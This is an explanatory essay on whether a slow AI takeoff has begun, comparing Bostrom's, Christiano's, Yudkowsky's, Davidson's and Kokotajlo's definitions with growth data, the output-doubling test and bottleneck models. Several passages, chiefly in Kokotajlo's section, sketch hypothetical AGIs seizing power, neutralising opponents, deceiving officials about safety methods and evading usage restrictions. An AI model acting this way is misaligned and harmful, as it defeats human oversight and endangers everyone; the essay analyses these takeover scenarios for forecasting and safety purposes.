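# Has a slow AI takeoff begun, and what would mark its start?

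## What a slow takeoff is and why its start is hard to date

In a slow takeoff, less powerful AI systems transform the economy for some years before very powerful AI arrives. In a fast takeoff, AI has little effect on the wider economy until shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Observers disagree about whether a slow takeoff has begun. Some say it has, because AI systems beat most people at certain kinds of programming and mathematics. Others say it has not, because they find no trace of it in economic growth. They disagree partly because writers on AI have given "takeoff" different starting points and used "slow" to mean anything from a few years to several centuries.

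### From Bostrom's takeoff to Christiano's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "takeoff" for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning a machine radically more capable than people. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his classes of speed. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Behind the classes stands a simple equation:

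rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention, and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. "Crossover" is his term for the point at which the AI's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Ordinary useful tools are far from that point. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. This saves the company 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast.

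Bostrom also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author was not persuaded. A comment beneath the guide gives a reason for doubt: projects often attract more effort without ever contributing as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does.

Bostrom defines takeoff as starting at human-level AI, so nothing earlier counts, however large its effects. That start is hard to date when systems are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, because there is no obvious moment at which they reach human level.

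Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shifted attention to the years before that line. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI before anybody built the more capable one. He also argued that the slightly worse version would itself transform the world, raising economic growth and military capabilities almost as much. If both claims hold, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world already in upheaval. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He also proposed a test to distinguish the two scenarios, based on how quickly world output doubles.

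"Slow" in this usage means lasting years. Bostrom would call a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence moderate if it took a few years, and Christiano's slow takeoff could well include a transition that Bostrom would call fast. Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, which is easy to miss given the word "slow".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the slow-takeoff view, objected in a running commentary on the essay that this phrasing doesn't specify what the effects are sooner than (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Counting from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than people who expect a fast one. The effects come "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, whose date is also disputed.

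Yudkowsky also rejected the second step of the argument. He argued that a precursor can contain nearly all the technology of its successor and have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just aircraft that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet. Christiano argues in his essay that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies select for it directly. Yudkowsky thought this was a reason AI might go differently, but not evidence that it would. The exchange doesn't settle the question, since each side can find technologies that fit its view. It does matter for dating a takeoff, because Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth of around 5% a year until an abrupt end, and in that case the start would never show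 up in economic statistics.

### The complaint about "slow"

Even some people who accept the idea dislike the name. In the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon recalled having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Raemon feared that policymakers would make the same mistake and take "slow" to mean "a long way off". The post proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Raemon thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" would also work, but did not expect people to keep using such long words.

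One substantive reason for the complaint is that a smooth takeoff may reach the most powerful systems sooner than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research throughout, so each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, while in a sharp takeoff that help comes only near the end. The researcher Tom Davidson describes the same trade-off in his *Takeoff speeds report* for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI able to do virtually every cognitive task a person can. For a given difficulty of training AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because earlier systems contribute less to the work.

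Scott Alexander, reviewing Davidson's research in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compared the situation to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every millimetre but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, treats speed and continuity as separate factors, and distinguishes both from "timelines", the question of when advanced AI arrives. A commenter under Raemon's post suggested a similar grid, with rapid or gradual takeoff on one side and soon or late onset on the other. "Slow" is still in use despite these alternatives. Anyone who says a slow takeoff has begun is making two claims, that the transformation has started early and that it will last for years.

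### Capabilities and impact

Even people who agree on terms may judge a takeoff differently, some by what AI can do and others by what it has changed. Davidson therefore distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed from impact takeoff speed. The first is how quickly AI improves as AI systems together approach and surpass human intelligence. The second is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one, comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

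Capabilities and impact can take off at different speeds. Capabilities could take off fast and impact slowly if AI passed from useful to superhuman within a year but the regulation, safety worries and other obstacles keeping it out of most of the economy gave way over several decades. Impact could also rise more steeply than capabilities if businesses adopted more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, because the effects would then bunch together. Davidson's extreme case is a world where regulation prevents nearly all economic effects until a misaligned AGI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force. He considered impact probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast.

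He gave each kind of takeoff a start and an end. By his main measure, the capabilities takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to software and working practices would be profitable, and that organisations could complete them within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace all the people doing those tasks. The impact takeoff starts when output grows by 5% a year and ends when it grows by 20% a year. He also suggested dating the start to when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to the world economy.

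In a set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimated that going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% would take about three years, with an aggressive estimate of half a year and a conservative one of sixteen years. In a slide titled "20% is an arbitrary startpoint", he answered that objection by estimating how fast world output would be doubling at different times before full automation. Ten years before, his median doubling time is 21.1 years. It falls to 8.4 years at five years before, 2.4 years at two years before, and 0.7 years at one year before.

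A doubling time of 21.1 years corresponds to growth of about 3.3% a year, which is close to the world's current rate. So on Davidson's median figures, someone who looked only at output a decade before full automation would see an ordinary economy. The model also assumes no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, and a real lag would delay the visible acceleration further. The model's inputs are very uncertain, and its results cannot show that such a decade has started, but they do show why ordinary growth figures cannot rule it out.

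### The economic measures

Most arguments about AI's impact rely on a few statistics. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods means that the flour in a loaf of bread is counted once, as part of the loaf's price. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and real growth is its percentage increase. World output, also called gross world product, is the GDP of all countries combined. GDP includes investment, so a new data centre adds to it in the year of construction, even if the AI it runs is never useful.

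Steady growth compounds, and a growth rate therefore implies a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% that is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer at low rates.)

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). It forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. The table compares these rates with the two Davidson chose to mark the start and end of an impact takeoff.

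| Real growth per year | Years for output to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 30 | United States, IMF forecast for 2026 and 2027 |
| 3.1% | 23 | World, IMF forecast for 2026 |
| 3.5% | 20 | World, 2025 |
| 5% | 14 | Start of impact takeoff for Davidson |
| 20% | 3.8 | End of the same interval |

Recent growth rates are in line with those of the past half-century. In the historical series that Davidson used, world output doubled in the 23 years to 2000 and again in the 19 years to 2019.

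Output can grow because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of both. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, and economists calculate it as a remainder:

growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of hours + growth of total factor productivity

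Here *a* is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose that in an invented country *a* is 0.4, capital grows by 3%, hours by 1% and output by 3%. Capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of output growth and hours for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points of total factor productivity growth. Labour productivity rises by about 2%. If the country builds data centres until its capital grows by 5%, while hours and total factor productivity grow as before, output growth rises to 3.8% and labour productivity growth to 2.8%. A boom in AI construction can therefore raise output per hour before AI has made any other work more efficient.

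### What a date requires

Dating the start of a takeoff requires a quantity to watch, a threshold, and a rule for deciding whether the quantity has passed the threshold. Many claims about takeoff lack at least one of these. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus wrote of an "economic singularity", in which information technology and AI cross "some boundary" and growth then rises rapidly. The quantity here is economic growth, but the boundary has no number.

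Even a numerical threshold like Davidson's 5% is not enough to date a takeoff. In the data he used, annual world growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, but its five-year average had not done so since 1974. A takeoff would therefore have begun in 2006 under a rule that counts a single year, but not under one that requires a five-year average. Davidson also excluded growth from recovery after a war or disaster, so someone has to judge what caused an acceleration as well as measure it.

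Growth figures for shorter periods are even less reliable. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, reports each quarter's growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth a full year would bring if all four quarters grew at the same pace. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows the rate at 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, 0.2% in the fourth, and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The economy would double in under 17 years at 4.3% and in almost 350 years at 0.2%. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had put growth in that last quarter at 3.4%, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%. The revision changed the quarter's output by only about 0.2%, but the conversion to an annual rate magnifies it.

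The Takeoff Tracker is an attempt to supply everything needed to date the start of a takeoff. It follows twelve economic indicators, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains the method in *Tracking the economic singularity*. For labour productivity growth, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020 and simulates the range of values that ordinary fluctuation could produce if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It compares the latest one-year average with that range. A value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. In mid-2026 the lab graded labour productivity growth neutral and saw no decisive evidence of takeoff in the twelve indicators together.

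It did grade the capital share as strong evidence, while noting that the share was continuing its historical upward trend. Because the lab holds each trend flat from 2010, a series that keeps rising as it did before can eventually count in favour of takeoff. The lab chose this method so that the persistence of a trend would count as evidence. If it had projected the old trend forward and looked for departures, the same rise would have been weaker evidence or none.

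## The output-doubling test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A takeoff is fast if no such four-year interval comes first, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out.

If output doubles in *n* years, it grows on average by a factor of 2^(1/*n*) a year.

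| Time to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025. Even a "slow" takeoff requires growth to average more than five times that rate for four years.

The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, because otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year for a long time and then doubles in a single year. Over the four years that end with the jump, output rises from 100 to 109 in the first three years and to 219 in the fourth, so it more than doubles even though growth was ordinary until the last year. The same is true of every one-year doubling unless output shrank in the three years before it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, avoids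 this problem by requiring the four-year doubling to come before the start of the one-year doubling. Output in the example grew by only 13% in the four years before the jump, so the takeoff was fast.

If a fast takeoff is defined as anything that isn't slow, it would include a future in which AI disappointed and growth stayed at 3% for good, because output would never double within four years. The test is useful only if growth eventually becomes explosive. Christiano assumed that it would, and he treated output as an indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including military advantages.

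Kokotajlo noted that many people adopted the test. AI Impacts, a research group, quoted it after remarking that the criteria for a takeoff were generally ambiguous. It also became a question on a public forecasting site, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), where 221 forecasters put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57% in April 2025. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) uses eight and two years instead, and 45 forecasters gave it a 61% chance that September. WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), on the same site, covers any four-year doubling before 2050, and 92 forecasters gave it a 43% chance in October 2025. That figure is probably lower because the question has a deadline, whereas the other two concern the order of events.

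### Why Christiano expected a slow takeoff

Christiano thought that AI too weak to double output in a year might still raise it by, say, 50% a year. He expected this weaker AI to arrive some years before the stronger kind because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make.

He supported this by arguing that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform it, since they would collect six months of enormous profits.

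Much of Christiano's essay deals with ways progress could jump. One is that someone could find a missing insight that suddenly makes everything work. He answered that past AI applications had not depended much on single insights. He also expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, which would leave few large gains that a newcomer could make cheaply.

Deployment could also produce a jump if businesses that take years to adopt today's AI adopted very powerful AI almost at once. Christiano expected businesses to adopt AI of intermediate power at an intermediate speed. He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He thought that by the time a process was fully automated, people would be adding only modestly to its output, so removing them would not cause a sudden surge.

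These arguments mostly support the claim that weaker systems come first. The test also requires a gap of several years before stronger systems arrive, long enough for businesses to put the weaker ones to work and for the world economy to double. Christiano's confidence in such a gap seems to come mainly from the incentive to build and sell useful systems as early as possible.

### Yudkowsky's reply

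Yudkowsky disputed the gap, and he and Christiano argued about it on a Discord server on 14 September 2021, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts. Yudkowsky granted that less powerful systems would come first, but he saw no reason to expect them to come years earlier or have much effect on the economy.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. Earlier nuclear systems also existed, but they had little net power output. A reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average and grows if each causes 1.001, even though the two reactors are nearly identical. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could have a similar threshold.

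He made the same point with the Wright brothers' prototypes, the chimpanzee brain and some cases from business. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions.

Yudkowsky also doubted that useful AI could enter the economy quickly. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Governments could raise output a great deal by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they do neither. An AI company might therefore have the technology for a true self-driving car, but end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

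Christiano thought the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build things, even if some jurisdictions did. He saw room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and data centres. He also argued that if AI's contribution grows smoothly, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, with a doubling time closer to a year. He questioned why this would happen only once AI was doubling its capability every ten seconds.

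Most of Yudkowsky's examples are single products or projects, while Christiano's claim concerns a whole industry. Yudkowsky conceded that industries sometimes make money before they develop their most important technology. But an industry can make a great deal of money without coming close to doubling world output, so this concession offers little support for Christiano's claim.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event that would distinguish their views sooner. Christiano suggested 10% growth in world output within a year, which he thought very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, and wanted to exclude a rebound from something like a pandemic. If AI clearly caused the growth, he would accept that events looked much more like Christiano's forecast. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until the end, so no comparable event would favour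 his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until doom. A year of 10% growth driven by AI would therefore be fairly strong evidence for Christiano's view, while years of ordinary growth are weak evidence for either view.

They also had to decide whose output counts. Yudkowsky was willing to argue for a fast takeoff under the rule if an AI transforming the solar system over a few days counted as a one-year doubling. Scott Alexander similarly writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that measuring takeoff by GDP probably works if somebody can put a dollar value on whatever AIs make for themselves after wiping out humanity. Ordinary national accounts can't value that output.

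### A two-part model of output

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a 2023 post, argues that the takeoff may be fast by Christiano's rule even if AI enters the economy steadily. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part grows much faster but starts out tiny, so it makes little difference to total output until AI is close to the transformative level. Output then rises abruptly, even though technical progress has been gradual.

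Christiano replied with a simple model. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is a sum:

*Y* = *H* + *A*

Here *H* is human output and *A* is AI output, which is multiplied by *g* every year. Suppose for now that *H* stays constant. Output doubles over the coming year if

*H* + *gA* = 2(*H* + *A*), and therefore *A* = *H* ÷ (*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output equals human output. Over that year, AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, so total output rises from 200% to 400%. If AI output grows by a factor *g* of 2 or less each year, total output never doubles in a year, because the constant human output makes the total grow more slowly than AI output.

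Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of *g*⁴. Over those four years, total output has grown by a factor of

(*g* − 1) ÷ (*g* − 2 + 1/*g*⁴).

The takeoff is slow if this factor is at least 2. The table shows total output for three values of *g*, with human output fixed at 100.

| Time | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the one-year doubling starts | 105 | 101 | 100 |
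| 3 years before | 113 | 104 | 101 |
| 2 years before | 132 | 111 | 103 |
| 1 year before | 180 | 133 | 113 |
| One-year doubling starts | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| One-year doubling ends | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Growth factor over the four years before it starts | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Type of takeoff | slow | boundary | fast |

The boundary is roughly a threefold increase in AI output each year, as Christiano said. If human output is constant, total output at *g* = 3 grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before the one-year doubling starts, so the boundary is slightly lower, at about 2.97. At *g* = 3, AI makes up little more than 1% of output at the start of those four years, and it raises total output by only 2.4% in the first of them.

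Human output will presumably keep growing, which makes the condition for a slow takeoff somewhat easier to meet. If it grows by 3% a year, the four-year factor at *g* = 3 rises from 1.98 to 2.19, and the takeoff becomes slow. At *g* = 4 the factor rises from 1.50 to 1.67, and the takeoff is still fast. The boundary between slow and fast rises to about *g* = 3.2.

The eight-year version of the rule is much stricter in this model. The calculation is the same in two-year steps, with *g*² in place of *g*, so the boundary lies at *g*² = 2.97, or *g* = 1.7. If human output grows by 3% a year, the boundary is about *g* = 1.9. If AI output multiplied by 2.5 each year, takeoff would be slow by the four-year version and fast by the eight-year version. Christiano presented the two versions as parallel, and forecasters on Metaculus gave them similar odds. They give the same result on a growth curve where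 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, but in the two-part model growth rises from its ordinary level much more suddenly.

A reply to Christiano gave a dollar example in which AI output starts at $9 billion in 2023, doubles every year, and raises world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. These figures are inconsistent, because ten doublings turn $9 billion into only about $9 trillion. At *g* = 2, the economy would also never double within a year. If AI output tripled every year instead, it would exceed $100 trillion by 2032.

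### Christiano's revised odds

In the 2023 exchange, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own rule, from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of this probability was on worlds close to the boundary, where output grows a good deal before the one-year doubling but doesn't quite double. His probability for the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky expects, in which AI in effect skips the intermediate stage, had kept falling and was now below 10%.

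He believed that AGI's economic output was then growing more than threefold a year. That rate implied a fast takeoff under the two-part model alone. He expected the real takeoff to be significantly slower, mostly because of complementarity (people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone).

Complementarity can make a takeoff slow that would be fast in the simple model, as an invented formula shows. Let output be *H* + *A* + 2√(*HA*), where *H* is human output, *A* is AI output and the last term is the gain from working together, and let AI output grow fourfold a year. With human output at 100, the one-year doubling again starts when AI output reaches 50, but total output is then 291 instead of 150. Four years earlier it was 109, so it has grown by a factor of 2.7 and the takeoff is slow. Complementarity gives AI more weight in the economy while there is still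 little of it, so growth picks up sooner.

Christiano thought one likely source of complementarity was the length of the tasks AI can handle, since an AI that does short tasks well still needs people for the long ones. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would produce an unambiguously slow takeoff. A commenter replied that complementarity was low enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that stays slow limits how much the whole can speed up. The reasoning is presumably that people would hold back much faster AI, so businesses would remove them altogether. The commenter agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely if this were wrong. The disagreement is therefore about bottlenecks (tasks that AI does not speed up) and how long they last.

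Christiano listed other reasons for a slower takeoff. AI research needs computers and large training runs as well as labour, and capital grows more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Researchers also get in one another's way, so doubling their number doesn't halve the time the work takes. Finally, rapid growth in investment had driven part of the recent progress, and that pace would be hard to keep up once investors were spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

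He had two reasons for going in the other direction. First, AI labour might go overwhelmingly into AI research, where only a small minority of people work. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could accelerate noticeably when AI did the work of millions of people, whereas in the two-part model AI has to match the output of billions. The economy could then look ordinary while AI research was already speeding up.

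The second was that adding more AI systems brought only very small economic returns in 2023. Christiano expected these returns to become at least as good as those from adding more human workers. The economic value of AI would then accelerate faster than the computing power behind it, and *g* would rise as transformative AI approached. Investment might accelerate too.

Christiano also thought the test's result could depend on how accountants value AI research. If they value an hour of it the same as an hour of other thinking, they may find little growth before the end. Valuing it by wages would give it more weight, because wages in AI research are much higher than average, perhaps 10 or even 100 times as high by the time it matters. He imagined alien accountants who assess everything on Earth by the present value of its future benefits, and thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by their figures.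 That may be a fair measure of AI's importance, but no statistical office could compile it.

He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AGI would earn before it became transformative. He guessed that in 2023 this revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. If it reached tens of trillions, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend strongly on how highly investors valued speculative AI ventures. He could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence, provided transformative AI arrived in the 2030s rather than the 2020s. On his assumptions, a short timeline makes a fast takeoff more likely because revenue has fewer years to grow.

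### Dating a start with the rule

Christiano's rule was meant to classify takeoffs, and it is awkward for dating them. Suppose that AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year and human output grows by 3%. World output grows by 6%, 11%, 21% and 40% over its first four-year doubling, which ends about a year before the first one-year doubling starts. Economists would know well before the end of the fourth year that something extraordinary was happening, but they would have to wait until that year ended before the rule let them name the first year as the start. Growth in that first year would have been 6%, which is high for the world economy but could have other causes.

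The takeoff's start date also depends on the length of the doubling period. On the same path, world output completes an eight-year doubling about five months before it completes a four-year one. Dating the takeoff from the beginning of the eight-year period rather than the four-year one would put its start more than four years earlier, though nothing in the economy changes on either date. At the earlier date, AI makes up about 0.05% of output and the economy is growing at its usual 3%.

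A comment under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* illustrates the same difficulty with a slower-growth scenario, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer who waits for a completed doubling would not suspect a new, faster mode of growth until the end of those seven years.

World output has not come close to doubling in any recent four-year period, so no slow takeoff has yet met Christiano's condition. One could still turn out to have begun in 2026. If the world economy grows by 3.1% this year, as the IMF forecast, it would then have to grow by an average of 25% a year for three years to double its 2025 output by 2029.

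## Why economic output may miss or lag the start

The output-doubling test assumes that a takeoff will show up in the economy while people can still respond to it. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) disputes this. He is mainly concerned with AI safety, so he most wants to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. This could be the day a developer deploys an AI with dangerous goals, or the day its training ends. It could also come years earlier, if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. He expected people to lose their influence gradually, not in a single day.

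### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo claimed that faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities, not a cause. Fusion power or space mining could also speed up the world economy, but he thought neither was likely to within about twenty years. Growth would therefore accelerate some time after AI acquires the capabilities that drive it. He compared forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the global temperature.

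Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones. The skills that win a political struggle or a war may be easier to develop than the skills that speed up an entire economy. The delay between developing a capability and seeing its effect may differ too. Suppose AI able to speed up the economy exists in 2028 but businesses take six years to adopt it, while AI able to seize power exists in 2031 and needs one year to do so. Growth then accelerates in 2034, two years after the point of no return, even though the economically useful AI came first. Output would be a good guide to the point of no return only if both the capabilities and the delays matched closely. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they do.

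Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the political effects might come before the economic ones. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be the power behind a political faction, but AI has to be cheaper than people to take over ordinary jobs. Speeding up the economy also requires designing products, testing them and building factories, while a hostile AI may only need to neutralise the few people who would oppose it, for instance by convincing officials that a defective safety method works. Growth could also stay ordinary because rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves. Kokotajlo noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before the Industrial Revolution raised world growth. He called the analogy far from perfect, and Christiano objected to it.

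Stories like these show that output could lag the point of no return, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo acknowledged that growth might come first, even by years, and in a later review of his essay he reported that Christiano still expected it to. Christiano argued that AI will shorten product development so much that businesses can deploy a system, and speed up the economy with it, before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but kept his view. They disagree about whether deployment will speed up as much as AI development does.

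### Kokotajlo's alternative to output

Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by what the world is like in the period before the first potential point of no return. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff:

- AI systems cause smaller failures, or "warning shots", that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
- The most important systems differ from one another and are not all adjusted copies of one model.
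- Many more people are worried about AI risk.
- Many projects contribute to progress in AI, not just a few.
- The world is already visibly strange, with important events happening fast.

Kokotajlo described two scenarios in which a takeoff is slow by one measure, either these conditions or output, and fast by the other. In one, the takeoff is slow by his conditions and fast by output. Businesses take years to deploy new technology, so world output keeps growing at 3% a year. Weaker AI is nevertheless very profitable, warning shots have occurred, and everyone is alarmed by the time a dangerous AGI appears. The AGI neutralises its opponents before the older inventions have reached most of the economy, and growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%.

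In the other scenario, a government requisitions the major computing centres and works with a leading technology company to scale up existing designs. They produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. But the AGI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and it still has to acquire more computing power and get around restrictions on its use. World output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Measured by output, this is a slow takeoff, even though people had little warning of the point of no return.

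### Regulation and slow adoption

Output may react late even for someone who cares only about the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that if regulation keeps AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, as Yudkowsky expects, the world could have very strong AI tools without much extra growth. The post argues that such a world would still need a name, because the same obstacles probably wouldn't keep people from using those tools in AI safety research. A commenter replied that other measures could track AI's impact, and asked which ones would have shown computers replacing typists. Counts of workers by occupation presumably would have, but GDP doesn't separately count typing done inside a firm.

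The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that even if AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the supply of new medicines will still depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. Other obstacles include employees who hate AI, firms that adopt everything late, and possible energy shortages. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, quoted the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Charles Jones (2026), in slides titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a well-known 2005 race between driverless vehicles.

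Cowen guessed that AI would raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, people would be about 16% richer after thirty years than if it had stayed at 2%. In any one year, though, half a point is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that lasting effects of current language models would probably take years to appear in output or productivity figures.

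Cowen also points out that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year, and he doesn't claim to know why. Jones makes a similar observation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed American life over 150 years, but none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. They may have kept growth from falling. If AI does the same, someone waiting for growth to depart from its trend will miss a transformation as large as electrification.

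### Bottlenecks

Bottlenecks limit how much AI raises output, even where people use it fully. Economists call one such bottleneck cost disease. When some industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, including in industries that haven't improved. The slow industries become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of spending. Suppose one sector grows by 10% a year and another not at all. Total growth is 5% when each makes up half of the economy, but only 2% once the fast sector's share has fallen to a fifth. Cowen thinks AI will strengthen this effect, because much of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise.

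Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti have modeled how strong such limits could be. Every task in their model is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes very cheap takes a smaller share of spending.

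Divide the economy's tasks into a group *A*, which AI will automate, and a group *B*, which it won't. If *A* and *B* also stand for the amounts of work done, in suitable units, total output *Y* satisfies

*Y*^(−*r*) = *A*^(−*r*) + *B*^(−*r*), where *r* = (1 − σ) ÷ σ.

Each term on the right, divided by *Y*^(−*r*), is that group's share of spending. If AI makes *A* infinite, the first term falls to zero. The second term stays the same, and it was a fraction 1 − *s* of the original total, where *s* is the share of spending that went to the automated tasks. Output therefore rises by a factor of

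(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

The table gives the resulting increase in GDP.

| Elasticity σ | Automating 2% of GDP | Automating one third | Automating half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5 unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist reports Jones's estimate that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones's model. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3, counts cognitive labour as a third of GDP and reports a gain of 18%, although its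 formula gives almost exactly 19%.

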